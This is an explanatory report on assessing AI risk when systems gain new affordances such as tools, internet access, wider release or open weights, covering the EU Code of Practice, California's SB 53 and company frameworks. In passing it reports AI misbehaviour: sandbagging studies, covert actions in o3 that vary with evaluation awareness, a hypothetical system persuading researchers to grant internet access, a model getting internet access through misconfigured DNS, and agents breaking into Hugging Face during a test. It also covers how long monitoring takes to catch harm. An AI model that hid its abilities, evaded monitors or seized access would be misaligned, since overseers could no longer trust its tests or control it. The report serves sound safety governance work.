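# Assessing the risk of giving an AI system new affordances: public release, internal use, internet access, tools and open weights

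## What an affordance is and how it differs from a capability

In AI governance, an affordance is a resource or opportunity an AI system has for affecting the world. Examples include an internet connection, a code interpreter, a payment account, and a large body of users who act on what the system writes. A capability is something the system can do. A developer can add affordances without changing the trained model, for example by giving it a browser or releasing a product to the public. Any safety tests the developer ran before then would have tested the model without the new affordances.

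*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of definitions around this point. All eight authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that audits AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment (goals or behaviour at odds with what the developers intended). The framework starts from the effects an AI system has on the world and works backwards. Effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its affordances, capabilities and tendencies. These in turn depend on the model's internal structure, its training, and the decisions of the company that trained it. The paper considers what an auditor could check at each step. It uses "audit" broadly, to cover risk assessments and capability tests as well as checks for compliance with rules, because most of the rules had not yet been written in 2023.

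### The definitions

The framework is for assessing systems rather than models. A *model* is a trained network's architecture and weights (the numbers set by training). A *system* is the model plus its prompts, databases and surrounding software. Assessing the whole system matters because models can pick up skills from text they are given. Suppose a model has no skill at cyberattacks, and its developer adds the documentation for a hacking tool to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every user's message. The weights haven't changed, but the system may now be able to carry out an attack.

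Sharkey and colleagues then divide a system's capabilities into three kinds, according to the affordances it is assumed to have. *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do with the affordances it has now. *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further affordances it can obtain from its present position. *Absolute capabilities* are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can obtain them.

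A trained chatbot that is stored on a disk and not loaded on any machine has the absolute capability to hold a conversation. It has no contextual capability to do so, because it isn't running, and no reachable one, because it can't do anything to get itself loaded. A system that has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection likewise has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it can find an online calculator and get the right sum. Six-digit addition is then a reachable capability, because the model can use an affordance it already has, the browser, to get another one, the calculator.

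Suppose a very capable system's only link to the outside is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it can persuade a researcher to give it internet access, its reachable capabilities already include everything it could do online, and an assessment that considered only the terminal would badly underestimate the system.

A *propensity* is a system's tendency to behave in one way when it could equally behave in another. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a propensity to refuse requests for harmful content. It still had the capability to produce that content, as users showed by finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round such refusals.

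### Why new affordances leave absolute capabilities alone

The framework's central claim is that new affordances enlarge a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but don't change its absolute capabilities. The paper has no notation for this, so let C(a) be the set of things a system can do with affordances a, and let a₀ be the affordances it has today. Its contextual capabilities are C(a₀). Its reachable capabilities are the union of C(a) over every a that the system can get to from a₀, including a₀ itself. Its absolute capabilities are the union of C(a) over every possible a. Connecting the system to the internet enlarges a₀, so the first two sets grow or stay the same. The third set doesn't change, because it already covers every possible a.

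So the claim is true by definition. It is useful because it separates facts about the trained system from facts about the system's situation. But the definition is very wide. "Any hypothetical set of affordances" would include a phone line to an expert chemist, or access to a much stronger AI system. Even a weak model that can pass on a message would then have enormous absolute capabilities. People who use the term generally mean something narrower. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later Apollo Research report, describes capabilities as what a system can do when testers draw out its abilities as well as possible and give it sufficient resources. That is probably the definition to keep in mind.

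A single change can also affect both affordances and capabilities. A plugin, for instance, consists of an interface, which is an affordance, and a prompt with instructions for using it. The prompt is part of the system, and Sharkey and colleagues hold that a different prompt gives a system different absolute capabilities. They treat scaffolding (software that lets a model act in repeated steps, call tools or pass work to other models) the same way, counting the program as an affordance and the prompts inside it as shaping capabilities. A product update that adds a tool therefore usually changes both, so an assurance that the model hasn't changed is weaker than it sounds. Because Sharkey and colleagues ask for renewed auditing when either changes, an assessor rarely has to decide which one a change affects.

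Since harm requires both the skill to do something and the means to do it, they put absolute capabilities and affordances on separate axes and recommend more scrutiny as either rises. Either can rise without the other. While a language model is being trained on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may rise steeply, though all it can do in that setting is output predictions for the current batch of data. A system of modest ability, on the other hand, can gain millions of users overnight.

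Capability and affordances are less independent in the most capable systems. An expensive, highly capable system is a more attractive target for thieves and is more likely to be able to copy itself out of the company's computers. Either event would give it affordances that nobody approved. Giving a highly capable system few affordances, which looks like the cautious choice, therefore gets harder to maintain as capability grows.

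### What determines a system's affordances

Sharkey and colleagues name four determinants of a system's affordances. The first is the extent of distribution, meaning how many people interact with the system and how deeply other systems depend on it. Public release, a leak or publishing the weights all increase it. The second is actuators, interfaces and scaffolding, which range from robot arms and code interpreters to a screen that a person reads.

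The third is whether training happens online or offline. In offline training, the developer collects the data beforehand, and the system's outputs mostly don't affect the outside world. In online training, the data come from the system's own interactions, and if those are with real people, training carries much of the risk of deployment. The paper therefore discusses affordances rather than drawing the usual line between training and deployment, since a system can have dangerous affordances before anyone has released it.

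Guardrails are the fourth. Unlike the other three, they limit what a system can do, for example by requiring a person's permission before it spends money or runs code.

The paper recommends that any proposed change to a system's affordances undergo an audit that includes risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a companion post from the same month, gives examples of such changes: deploying the system to the public, to researchers or inside the company, giving it access to the internet or to tools, and open-sourcing it. It adds that an assessor should ask who is getting access and to what, because letting people query a model is different from letting them fine-tune it (train it further) or giving them the weights.

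Both documents split the work between two audits. A deployment audit examines the affordances that the developer means to grant. A security audit examines those that a system might gain without the developer intending it, such as through theft of the weights or a gap in the isolation around it. A company could pass the deployment audit and still fail the security audit. For example, it might have a sensible plan to limit a model to fifty vetted researchers, but the plan would be irrelevant if someone stole the weights.

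The companion post acknowledges that audits could achieve little when it was published, because auditors could only make recommendations that companies were free to ignore. An auditor with a few large customers also has a reason to please them, a problem the post compares to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Apollo Research conducts audits itself, so its case for more auditing is partly a case for its own services. However, it proposes that regulators choose the auditor instead of the companies, which would make it harder for auditors to win business by pleasing the companies they audit.

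Stix and colleagues later refined the concept by separating affordances from permissions, the actions a system is authorised to take. For example, a system may have access to a social media site, which lets it read posts, but lack permission to publish any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes "access" from "permissions", and also considers the criticality of whatever the system is connected to.

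Stix and colleagues also give a practical reason for concentrating on affordances. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. But a developer can decide today whether a task needs internet access. They admit that limiting affordances will get harder, since restrictions make systems less useful and developers face commercial pressure to loosen them.

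### What a failed test shows

Scaling scrutiny to a system's absolute capabilities requires knowing what they are. The usual way to find out is a behavioural test, which gives the system a task and checks whether it succeeds. Success shows that the system can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have withheld a necessary tool or written a poor prompt, or the system may have underperformed on purpose. In the notation above, a test samples C(a) only for the set of affordances the tester supplied. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against overstating what behavioural tests can guarantee.

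Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory errors, in one security benchmark. With better scaffolding from another team, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

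The same thing happens with much stronger models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the software around it kept the model's private reasoning between moves and summarised old history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a higher number, but the benchmark's organisers found a similar gap with a later model, GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's memory features. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The games are harmless, but a tester who saw only the 17.5% would have badly underestimated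 what the model could do.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to study because researchers must first train a model to do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers could not reliably distinguish models trained to hide an ability from ordinary models, although further training on a single correct example revealed the hidden ability.

*Propensities* are harder to establish than capabilities. One success in any setting proves a capability, but a claim about what a system tends to do requires testing it in a representative sample of the settings it will encounter. Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%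 when they removed passages about possibly being in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The post concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal states as well as its outputs.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) objects to the vocabulary of dangerous capabilities because most people are capable of many dangerous things and don't do them. It suggests looking instead for the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour. This seems right, and it is why the framework includes propensity. But it would make assessments depend mainly on propensity, which is harder to measure than capability.

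The absence of a capability can sometimes be proved. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that anyone who knows how GPT-2, an early text model, is built can conclude that it cannot process audio. The paper rightly calls this example trivial. For more worrying capabilities, the typical argument that a model lacks them relies on tests. Evaluators break a threat down into the capabilities it depends on, set tasks for each, and use the results to estimate the probability that the model has those capabilities. Each result can be too low for the reasons above.

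How much this matters depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, even if they don't find everything the model can do. This is easier if testers have things the attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Outperforming attackers isn't enough when the threat is a misaligned system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no tester found.

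A low score under the scheme therefore applies to one model with the tools and prompts used in the test, on the date it was tested. It supports deploying that configuration or a more restricted one, but it provides little evidence about a version with a browser attached. It can also go out of date when someone outside the company publishes better scaffolding, even if the company has changed nothing. A sensible tester gives the system more affordances in the test than it will have in use, and allows for performance somewhat above the best result.

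A developer can list and limit a system's affordances, but a safety case that rests on them alone works only as long as the limits hold. Whether they hold depends on what the system can reach from within them. For the system at the terminal, what it can reach depends on how persuasive it is. Persuasiveness is an absolute capability, and tests can only establish a minimum level for it.

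## Which changes call for a new assessment

Developers often change a model's tools, permissions, users and guardrails, so they need a rule for deciding which changes require a new risk assessment. Reassessing after every change is impractical, but reassessing only when they train a new model would miss too many changes that affect risk.

### The argument and the objections to it

A system's risk depends on its affordances as well as its capabilities, and its affordances can change while the trained model stays the same. A company that assesses risk only at training or first release will therefore miss some increases in risk.

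"Some" is a weak word, and the argument doesn't show how large the missed increases are. It also assumes that the original assessment didn't allow for the new affordance. A developer could avoid many later assessments by testing the model at the start with every tool it expects to add. This is sensible, but it can't cover scaffolding that hasn't been written yet.

The main objections are practical. AI products change weekly, but the EU's code of practice, described below, gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. A product would therefore go through four versions before testers finished with the first. Assessment also takes time from people who could be building safeguards. And most changes are harmless, so a chatbot that gains the ability to display tables, for example, doesn't need a new bioweapons evaluation.

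Sharkey and colleagues mostly set these objections aside because their framework explicitly prioritizes safety over cost and political viability. They give no threshold below which a change is exempt. In one place, however, they limit the recommendation to decisions that *expand* affordances, which would exempt a change that only adds a filter.

A better reply is that only material changes should count, meaning changes that could alter the conclusion of the last assessment.

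This answers all the practical objections at once, but it depends on someone being able to tell which changes are material.

### What the EU Code requires

The most detailed rules on which changes call for a new assessment are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the Code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

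Throughout a model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. Measure 1.2 suggests basing these points on time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce its answers) or affordances. For example, a developer could schedule a quick check whenever its user numbers double or the model gets a new kind of tool. These are only suggestions, so a developer could also propose a set of triggers that leaves out affordances and try to justify that to the AI Office.

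In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must do this before placing a model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still hold.

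Measure 7.6 gives examples of grounds for reassessment. One is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute. Others are a material change in how people use the model or build it into products, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one from another company, and new evaluation methods that cast doubt on old results. A reassessment can therefore be due even when the developer has changed nothing.

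The deadline depends on what triggered the assessment. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The Code doesn't define a deliberate change to a model, but its glossary treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. Adding a browser therefore probably counts as a deliberate change, if the change is material.

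Appendix 1.3.3 lists "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The list includes:

- access to tools, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure
- scalability, such as the ability to run many copies in parallel
- the release and distribution strategy
- the level of human oversight
- the number of business users and end users
- how easily attackers could remove the guardrails or steal the model
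- interactions with other AI systems

The list also includes items that people wouldn't ordinarily call affordances, such as poor explainability and the balance between attackers and defenders. The Code doesn't define "affordance" or indicate which entries are affordances and which are the "other" sources. This matters less because a developer must consider the whole list when identifying risks.

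Appendix 2 reduces developers' duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it raises no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk), and has no known difference that would foreseeably make it materially more dangerous. Its developer can then skip outside evaluators and some of the regular reporting.

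Benchmarks mainly measure capabilities, so they are unlikely to show the danger of a new affordance. If a model had the same scores as its predecessor but a new connection to payment systems, it would lose the relief only under the last condition, which depends on what the developer knows and can foresee.

The Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. On the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the underlying rules took effect.

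### California's test and the companies' own rules

California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, leaves more to the developer. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

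The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it determines that a model has changed enough to require a new report. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

It isn't clear whether a new tool could ever count as a modification, and a company could defend either reading of the statute. The rule for adding up training compute mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that modifications are changes to the trained model. But the statute defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include the software around the network.

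The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if it doesn't. The company's definition of a substantial modification therefore has legal force. This gives companies a reason to define the term loosely, because a company that promises to reassess after every new tool could be penalized for failing to do so. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

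One public dispute over the law concerned a new model rather than a modified one. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The allegation was not an enforcement action, and it does not clarify what "substantially modified" means.

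Company safety frameworks are older than these laws. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic recommended that federal law require developers to update their published safety documentation "if models are substantially modified", which is close to California's wording and leaves the same question open. Anthropic (2026) later proposed covering developers based on their training compute and either revenue or research spending, though it accepted that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Under the proposed rule, new affordances alone would not bring a small developer's model under the law.

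OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It provides for evaluations before deployment and says risk assessment may continue throughout a model's life. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. Some of the framework's danger levels assume affordances. For example, the highest level for cyberattacks includes a "tool-augmented" model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Better tools could therefore move an unchanged model up a level.

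When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for how it manages the most serious risks. In an earlier update to that framework, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", and its examples included Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and deep research, which searches the web and writes reports. So OpenAI has assessed products that were new mainly in what they could do online. This is encouraging, but a promise about releases leaves open whether OpenAI will do a new assessment when an existing product gets a new tool.

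### Judging materiality, and adding up small changes

The Code ties whether a change is material to a written justification, and this is its most useful feature here. Suppose a developer considers a model with strong hacking skills acceptable because the model can't reach a network. Any network access is then material, however little engineering it takes. If the justification is instead that the model has no such skills, the same access may matter much less. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to write down in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, so the developer makes some of these decisions before it has a launch date to meet.

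The effort a change takes is a poor guide to its importance. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method of further training that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the original training compute. They conclude that the need for an audit should depend on how much capability a round of training may add, regardless of its length. Effort is also a poor guide for changes to affordances, since someone can grant a dangerous permission by ticking a box.

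Written conditions cover only the changes that someone foresaw. For other changes, the developer can ask whether the new configuration falls within the range the testers tried, and whether it makes possible a kind of harm that their scenarios left out. Quick automated tests help, but a low score is only weak evidence of safety, and OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The company deciding whether a change is material usually also wants to ship it, which is a conflict of interest.

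Small changes can add up. Suppose a developer ignores any change that raises its estimate of a risk by less than 5%. Twenty changes that each raise the estimate by 4% would more than double it (1.04^20 is about 2.19), but none would trigger an assessment. Changes can also raise the risk by more than the product of their separate effects. A system might be fairly safe with only a code interpreter or only a network connection, but with both it can download and run software.

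A developer should compare each new configuration with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with last week's version. Measure 7.6 supports this comparison because its test is whether the existing justification still holds, and that justification dates from the last report. A developer that reviews product changes separately could overlook the changes' combined effect, so someone has to keep a running list of them.

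The Code also requires developers to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. The text omits the word "materially" here, so, read literally, a few small changes would remove the exemption. Separate exemptions cover models that qualify as similarly safe and developers who are about to release a more capable model within a month.

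The six-month rule doesn't cover cheaper and older models, which can have far more users and integrations than the flagship. The relief for similarly safe models could also allow drift if each model served as the reference for the next. Appendix 2 doesn't clearly settle whether this is allowed. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it under the relief arguably hasn't.

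### Hard cases

Sharkey and colleagues assess systems, whereas the Code regulates models, though developers are expected to consider the surrounding software as far as they can foresee it. The two approaches therefore classify several ordinary changes differently.

**More computation at answer time** is a possible ground for reassessment under the Code, which doesn't classify it as a change in capabilities or in affordances. Sharkey and colleagues don't list it separately, but computing power fits their definition of an affordance. The label matters less than the size of the effect, which was large in GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results. A developer that raises the default amount of computation should check that its testers used at least as much. If they did, the increase alone probably doesn't call for a new assessment.

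**A new system prompt or database.** Sharkey and colleagues count both as parts of the system, so a change to either calls for renewed auditing, and they ask for "significant auditing" when a database changes. Under the Code, the Model Report must include the system prompt, but a new prompt requires a reassessment only if it materially undermines the justification. The Code doesn't list databases separately, and a new one would probably count as a change in how the model is built into a system. The Code's approach seems better for prompts, which companies edit constantly, often just to adjust the tone. But a database of hacking manuals deserves the scrutiny that Sharkey and colleagues recommend.

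**Persistent memory** lets a system carry information from one conversation to the next. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish databases that a developer compiles beforehand, which an auditor can check once, from those that grow during use, which need constant checking. Memory is the second kind. Under the Code, launching the feature could be a deliberate change that requires assessment first, but the memories that accumulate afterwards are not something the developer deliberately puts on the market. Tests with an empty memory would miss most of what matters, so testers should fill it with the kind of material that months of use might leave there, and the developer should keep monitoring it after launch.

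Suppose a developer cuts its price and the number of users multiplies. Sharkey and colleagues would want an audit before the cut, because they warn that sudden jumps in distribution bring sudden jumps in what a system can do. The Code lists the number of users as a source of risk, and a material change in use is a ground for updating the report. But a price cut doesn't change the model, so the developer can probably cut the price first and update the report afterwards. SB 53 appears to require nothing, since the developer is selling the same version to more people.

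When a model gains users, it is reasonable to delay a new assessment if the new users resemble the old ones and the main danger doesn't grow with scale. Delay is less reasonable for manipulation, because much of the danger comes from how many people the model reaches. Lower prices also let one attacker buy more attempts, which matters when a model that fails at first succeeds after several tries.

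**Removing a guardrail** expands the system's affordances and calls for an audit, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The Code usually lists safety mitigations separately from affordances, but the result should be much the same, because a justification that relied on a filter no longer holds once the filter is removed. If the developer showed that the risk was acceptable without the filter, removing it may not be a material change. Sharkey and colleagues class trained-in refusals as propensities, so in their framework training them away changes the model's tendencies, not its affordances.

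**A tool from an outside developer.** The recommendation to audit proposed changes is hard to follow here, because the outside developer may never tell the model's maker about the tool. The Code requires the maker to update its report if new integrations materially undermine its justification, but only within a reasonable time of finding out. SB 53 concerns versions that the frontier developer itself deploys, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The best time to deal with outside tools is therefore before outsiders can connect them. The model's maker can test what a dangerous but plausible tool would let the model do, and restrict the connection if the results show an unacceptable risk.

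## What the assessment should check

Once a developer has judged a change material, it has to find out whether the new configuration is safe enough. A good way to do this is to compare the configuration it last assessed with the one it wants to launch. In order, the assessor should:

1. describe the present and proposed configurations exactly
2. list the ways in which the difference could lead to harm, through misuse, accidents or the system's own unwanted actions
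3. test the model in the proposed configuration
4. test the guardrails while someone tries to defeat them
5. find out how fast anyone would notice harm, and whether the developer could reverse the change
6. compare the results with criteria fixed before the tests
7. record who made the decision, and why

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers most of this list in the four steps of its full assessment, described earlier. Identifying the risks includes writing scenarios for how each could come about. Analysing them means gathering background information, testing the model, modelling how it could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The Code has no separate step for speed and reversibility, but it tells developers to consider both when they identify risks. They deserve a separate check when affordances change, because a developer can withdraw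 a tool in minutes but can't recall a secret that the tool has leaked.

### Describing the configurations

A description is exact enough if another team could rebuild the system from it. It should cover the model version, the system prompt, every tool and what the system may do with it, the data the system can read, the computation allowed for each answer, the users, and the guardrails. "Astra with web access" leaves out too much, because a browser that only fetches pages poses different risks from one that can log in to accounts and submit forms.

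The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize published on the same day, shows how much such details can matter. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that runs a model through a test), which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a different harness. The two runs also used different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the settings match. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at "max", and 54.8% and 99.9% at "high". The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so an assessor can't assume that a stronger configuration will cost an attacker more.

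If attackers would build a special software harness for their task, a risk assessor should test the model with one too. Benchmark organisers can sensibly exclude such software because they need to compare models fairly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an argument about OpenAI's own run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% in the official test. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that all of a provider's customers can use, as long as the provider reports the settings and the cost, but he ruled out software built for the benchmark.

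Published scores can also change. ARC Prize revised five metrics after the Astra launch, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). An assessor who relies on someone else's results should therefore note which version they used.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes defining a system's limits as an *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the specific conditions in which the designers expect the system to behave properly. A driverless car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight, and a good record there is little evidence that the car can handle a village street in snow. Khlaaf argues that without such limits nobody can properly evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses.

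Companies sell these models for almost any use and can't predict everything people will ask of them, so a domain that listed every permitted task would be endless. Listing affordances works better. A developer can list the tools an assistant may call and the accounts it may use, and have ordinary software block the rest. It can then check whether a proposed change falls outside the list.

### Listing what could go wrong

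The assessment should test separately for misuse, accidents and unwanted actions the system takes on its own. Suppose a company wants to let its assistant send email. A fraudster could use it to write to thousands of people. The assistant could accidentally send a confidential file to the wrong person. It could also email a colleague for a password it needs to finish a task, although nobody told it to. Separate tests are needed because a filter that catches fraud may not stop a file from going to the wrong person.

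Khlaaf distinguishes a *hazard*, a condition that can result in harm, from a *risk*, which takes into account the hazard's probability and severity. It is better to list the hazards first and estimate the risks afterwards, because people otherwise tend to leave out anything that sounds unlikely without checking whether it is. Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, because a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still harm other people. The list should therefore include harms that happen when the new tool works as designed.

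No method reliably makes the list complete. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and surrounding software. They add that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. The criticism comes partly from an insider, since Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code.

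The Code suggests consulting incident databases, literature reviews, interviews with experts and lay people, and information about near misses with similar models. It also covers whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm and whether one risk could set off others. For a change of affordances, it is worth checking what each existing tool could do in combination with the new one.

### Testing the model and the guardrails

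Appendix 3 of the Code sets two minimum standards for drawing out a model's abilities. Testers must be at least as skilled at doing so as the misusers in the relevant scenario, and they must match the context in which the developer expects the model to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. That context includes integrations the developer is planning or considering, as well as any it knows are used with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that is giving its model a browser now and considering code execution for the spring should therefore test the model with both.

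The likely misusers' skill depends on the scenario, and the Code leaves the developer to decide it. The Code is more specific about the related problem of model weight theft, where it describes non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer could describe its misuse scenarios in the same way. "Criminals" could mean one person with a free account or a team with its own engineers, and a test that matches the first may be far too weak for the second.

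The Code also requires that testers have adequate computing budgets and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. It calls for engineers who can find bugs or refusals that make the model look less able than it is. The Model Report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much the case for launching depends on the safeguards.

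The more a decision depends on particular guardrails, the more thoroughly the developer must test them. Under the Code, the assessment covers whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The tests must include deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

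Such tests can find holes but can't show that none remain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August while it hardened its research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that on 20 September a model in training still got limited internet access through misconfigured DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

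Testing a proposed configuration can also be dangerous, because the test may give the system the very affordances being assessed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It makes sense to start with imitation tools and move to real ones only when the results justify it. Imitation tools make the test less realistic, however, because an imitation website behaves only in the ways its builder thought of.

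### Noticing harm and reversing the change

OpenAI's targets suggest how long a response can take. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. If the concern involves a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under these targets, it can take up to an hour for staff to pause the activity. Stopping is much faster than deciding to stop. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a command.

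An hour may be fine for a slow campaign of fraud, but it is too long if the system can copy a database in two minutes. The hour also starts only when the monitoring detects something, so it doesn't cover harm that the monitors miss. Monitoring also adds to the computation it monitors, by 20% in OpenAI's estimate for its own system, which gives any company a reason to monitor less as use grows.

A developer can measure some of this before launch by staging a harmless violation without warning the people on duty and timing their response. It should also test turning the new affordance off, which is easy on the first day but harder after customers have spent a year building products on it. Some harms will remain even after the affordance is off, since money that has left an account may never be recovered and a leaked trade secret can't be made secret again.

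### Criteria and the decision

The developer should set its criteria before it sees the results, since it will otherwise be tempted to choose criteria that the results meet. The Code requires measurable tiers of risk for each of its four listed dangers, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Developers must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures.

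Tiers suit changes of affordances poorly, because a dangerous new tool may not move a model into a higher tier. The developer still can't ignore the tool, since its final decision must take account of everything the assessment found. But a developer that changes affordances often would do better to add risk estimates to its tiers. Developers must also leave a safety margin for capability gains after the tests, for tests that failed to draw out the model's abilities, and for guardrails that attackers might defeat.

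OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. A system that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. The framework concentrates on dangers that meet several criteria, including being "net new", which is close to marginal risk, the risk added to what people could already do.

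The last step is to record who made the decision. Under the Code, the developer must describe in its Model Report how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. A company can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by putting risk assessment under someone who doesn't also run research or product development. Companies divide the work differently. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 survey on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, while Google DeepMind sends response plans to internal councils once a model reaches an alert threshold.

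OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety argument for a training run, and that each of them can veto the run. The proposal, which IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* summarises, would also make the managers in charge of a run answerable for the argument in their performance reviews. A personal veto seems better than a committee vote, because it is harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the decision was someone else's. But everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants to train the model.

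### Safety cases

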